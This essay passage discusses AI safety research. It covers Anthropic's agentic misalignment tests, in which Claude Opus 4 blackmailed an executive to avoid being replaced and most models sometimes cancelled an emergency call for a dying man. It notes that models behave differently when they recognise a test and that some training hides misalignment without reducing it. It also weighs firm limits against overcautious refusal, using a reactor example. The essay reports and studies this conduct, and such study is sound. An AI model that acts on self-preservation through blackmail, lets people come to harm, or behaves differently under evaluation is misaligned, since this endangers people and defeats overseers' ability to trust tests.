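Developers can train a model to pass tests of drastic action without making it safer in other situations. In tests from June 2025 of what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, a model working for a fictional company learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs of one version. In a more extreme version, the executive was dying in an overheated server room, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services, which it was supposed to do only for false alarms. Most of the models tested cancelled the call at least some of the time. The researchers described that scenario as extremely contrived.

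Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that some later training lowered the rate of such behaviour on these tests but did not improve results on separate automated audits. The company calls this training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without much reducing it. Training Claude on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably worked better, even though these texts looked nothing like the tests. Training it to explain why some actions are better than others also worked better. These results, which come from audits rather than emergencies, are evidence that written guidance can change behaviour if a model learns the reasons along with the rule.

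A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In another experiment from the June 2025 series, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real and 7% of runs where it stated that it was being tested. The new Model Spec addresses this by telling models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise. The reactor's owners would have to rely on that instruction, because they can test how the controller handles a runaway reaction only in simulation.

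### Firm limits and preventable disasters

One argument for firm limits on what a model does alone, which applies however good its forecasts are, is that anyone can see when the model has crossed one. If a model may break a limit for a good enough reason, it can produce a persuasive reason after every breach, and investigators will disagree about whether to worry. Firm limits also make it pointless to deceive a model with a fake emergency.

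The opposing view appears in Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from 1942, which forbids a robot to injure a human being "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". In his 1947 story "Little Lost Robot", engineers remove the clause about inaction because their robots keep pulling people away from radiation exposures too brief to hurt them. These rescues are false alarms in the sense used here. The roboticist Susan Calvin points out that a robot without that clause could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then not catch it.

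Anthropic's hard constraints contain only the first half of such a law. They restrict what Claude does but do not require it to prevent harm by others, so Claude can always satisfy all of them by refusing. A controller that refused to act would satisfy them even if the reactor then exploded. Anthropic also tells Claude in the constitution that excessive caution has real downsides, so the constraints are a minimum, and satisfying them does not make refusal the right answer.

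A firm limit costs more when the system it restrains is more skilled. Suppose one reactor emergency in ten has a 20% chance of ending in an explosion and the other nine have none, so the average risk is 2%. A controller that cannot tell them apart does best by quenching every time, which costs 50 million per emergency. A controller that can recognise the dangerous emergencies quenches only in those, which costs 5 million per emergency on average. Forbidding the quench costs an average of 100 million per emergency in either case, so the ban wastes 50 million with the poor forecaster and 95 million with the good one.

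Anthropic says it expects to give its models more freedom to act as trust in them improves. Limiting what a model may do can help produce evidence for that trust. A controller that isn't allowed to quench the reactor can still record when it would have done so, and because no quench takes place, people can see whether the harm follows. At the reactor, collecting twenty emergencies that the good forecaster marked as dangerous would take forty years and involve about four explosions. A programming agent that has to ask before deleting anything could build up a comparable record within weeks, because its users can check each file it asks to delete.
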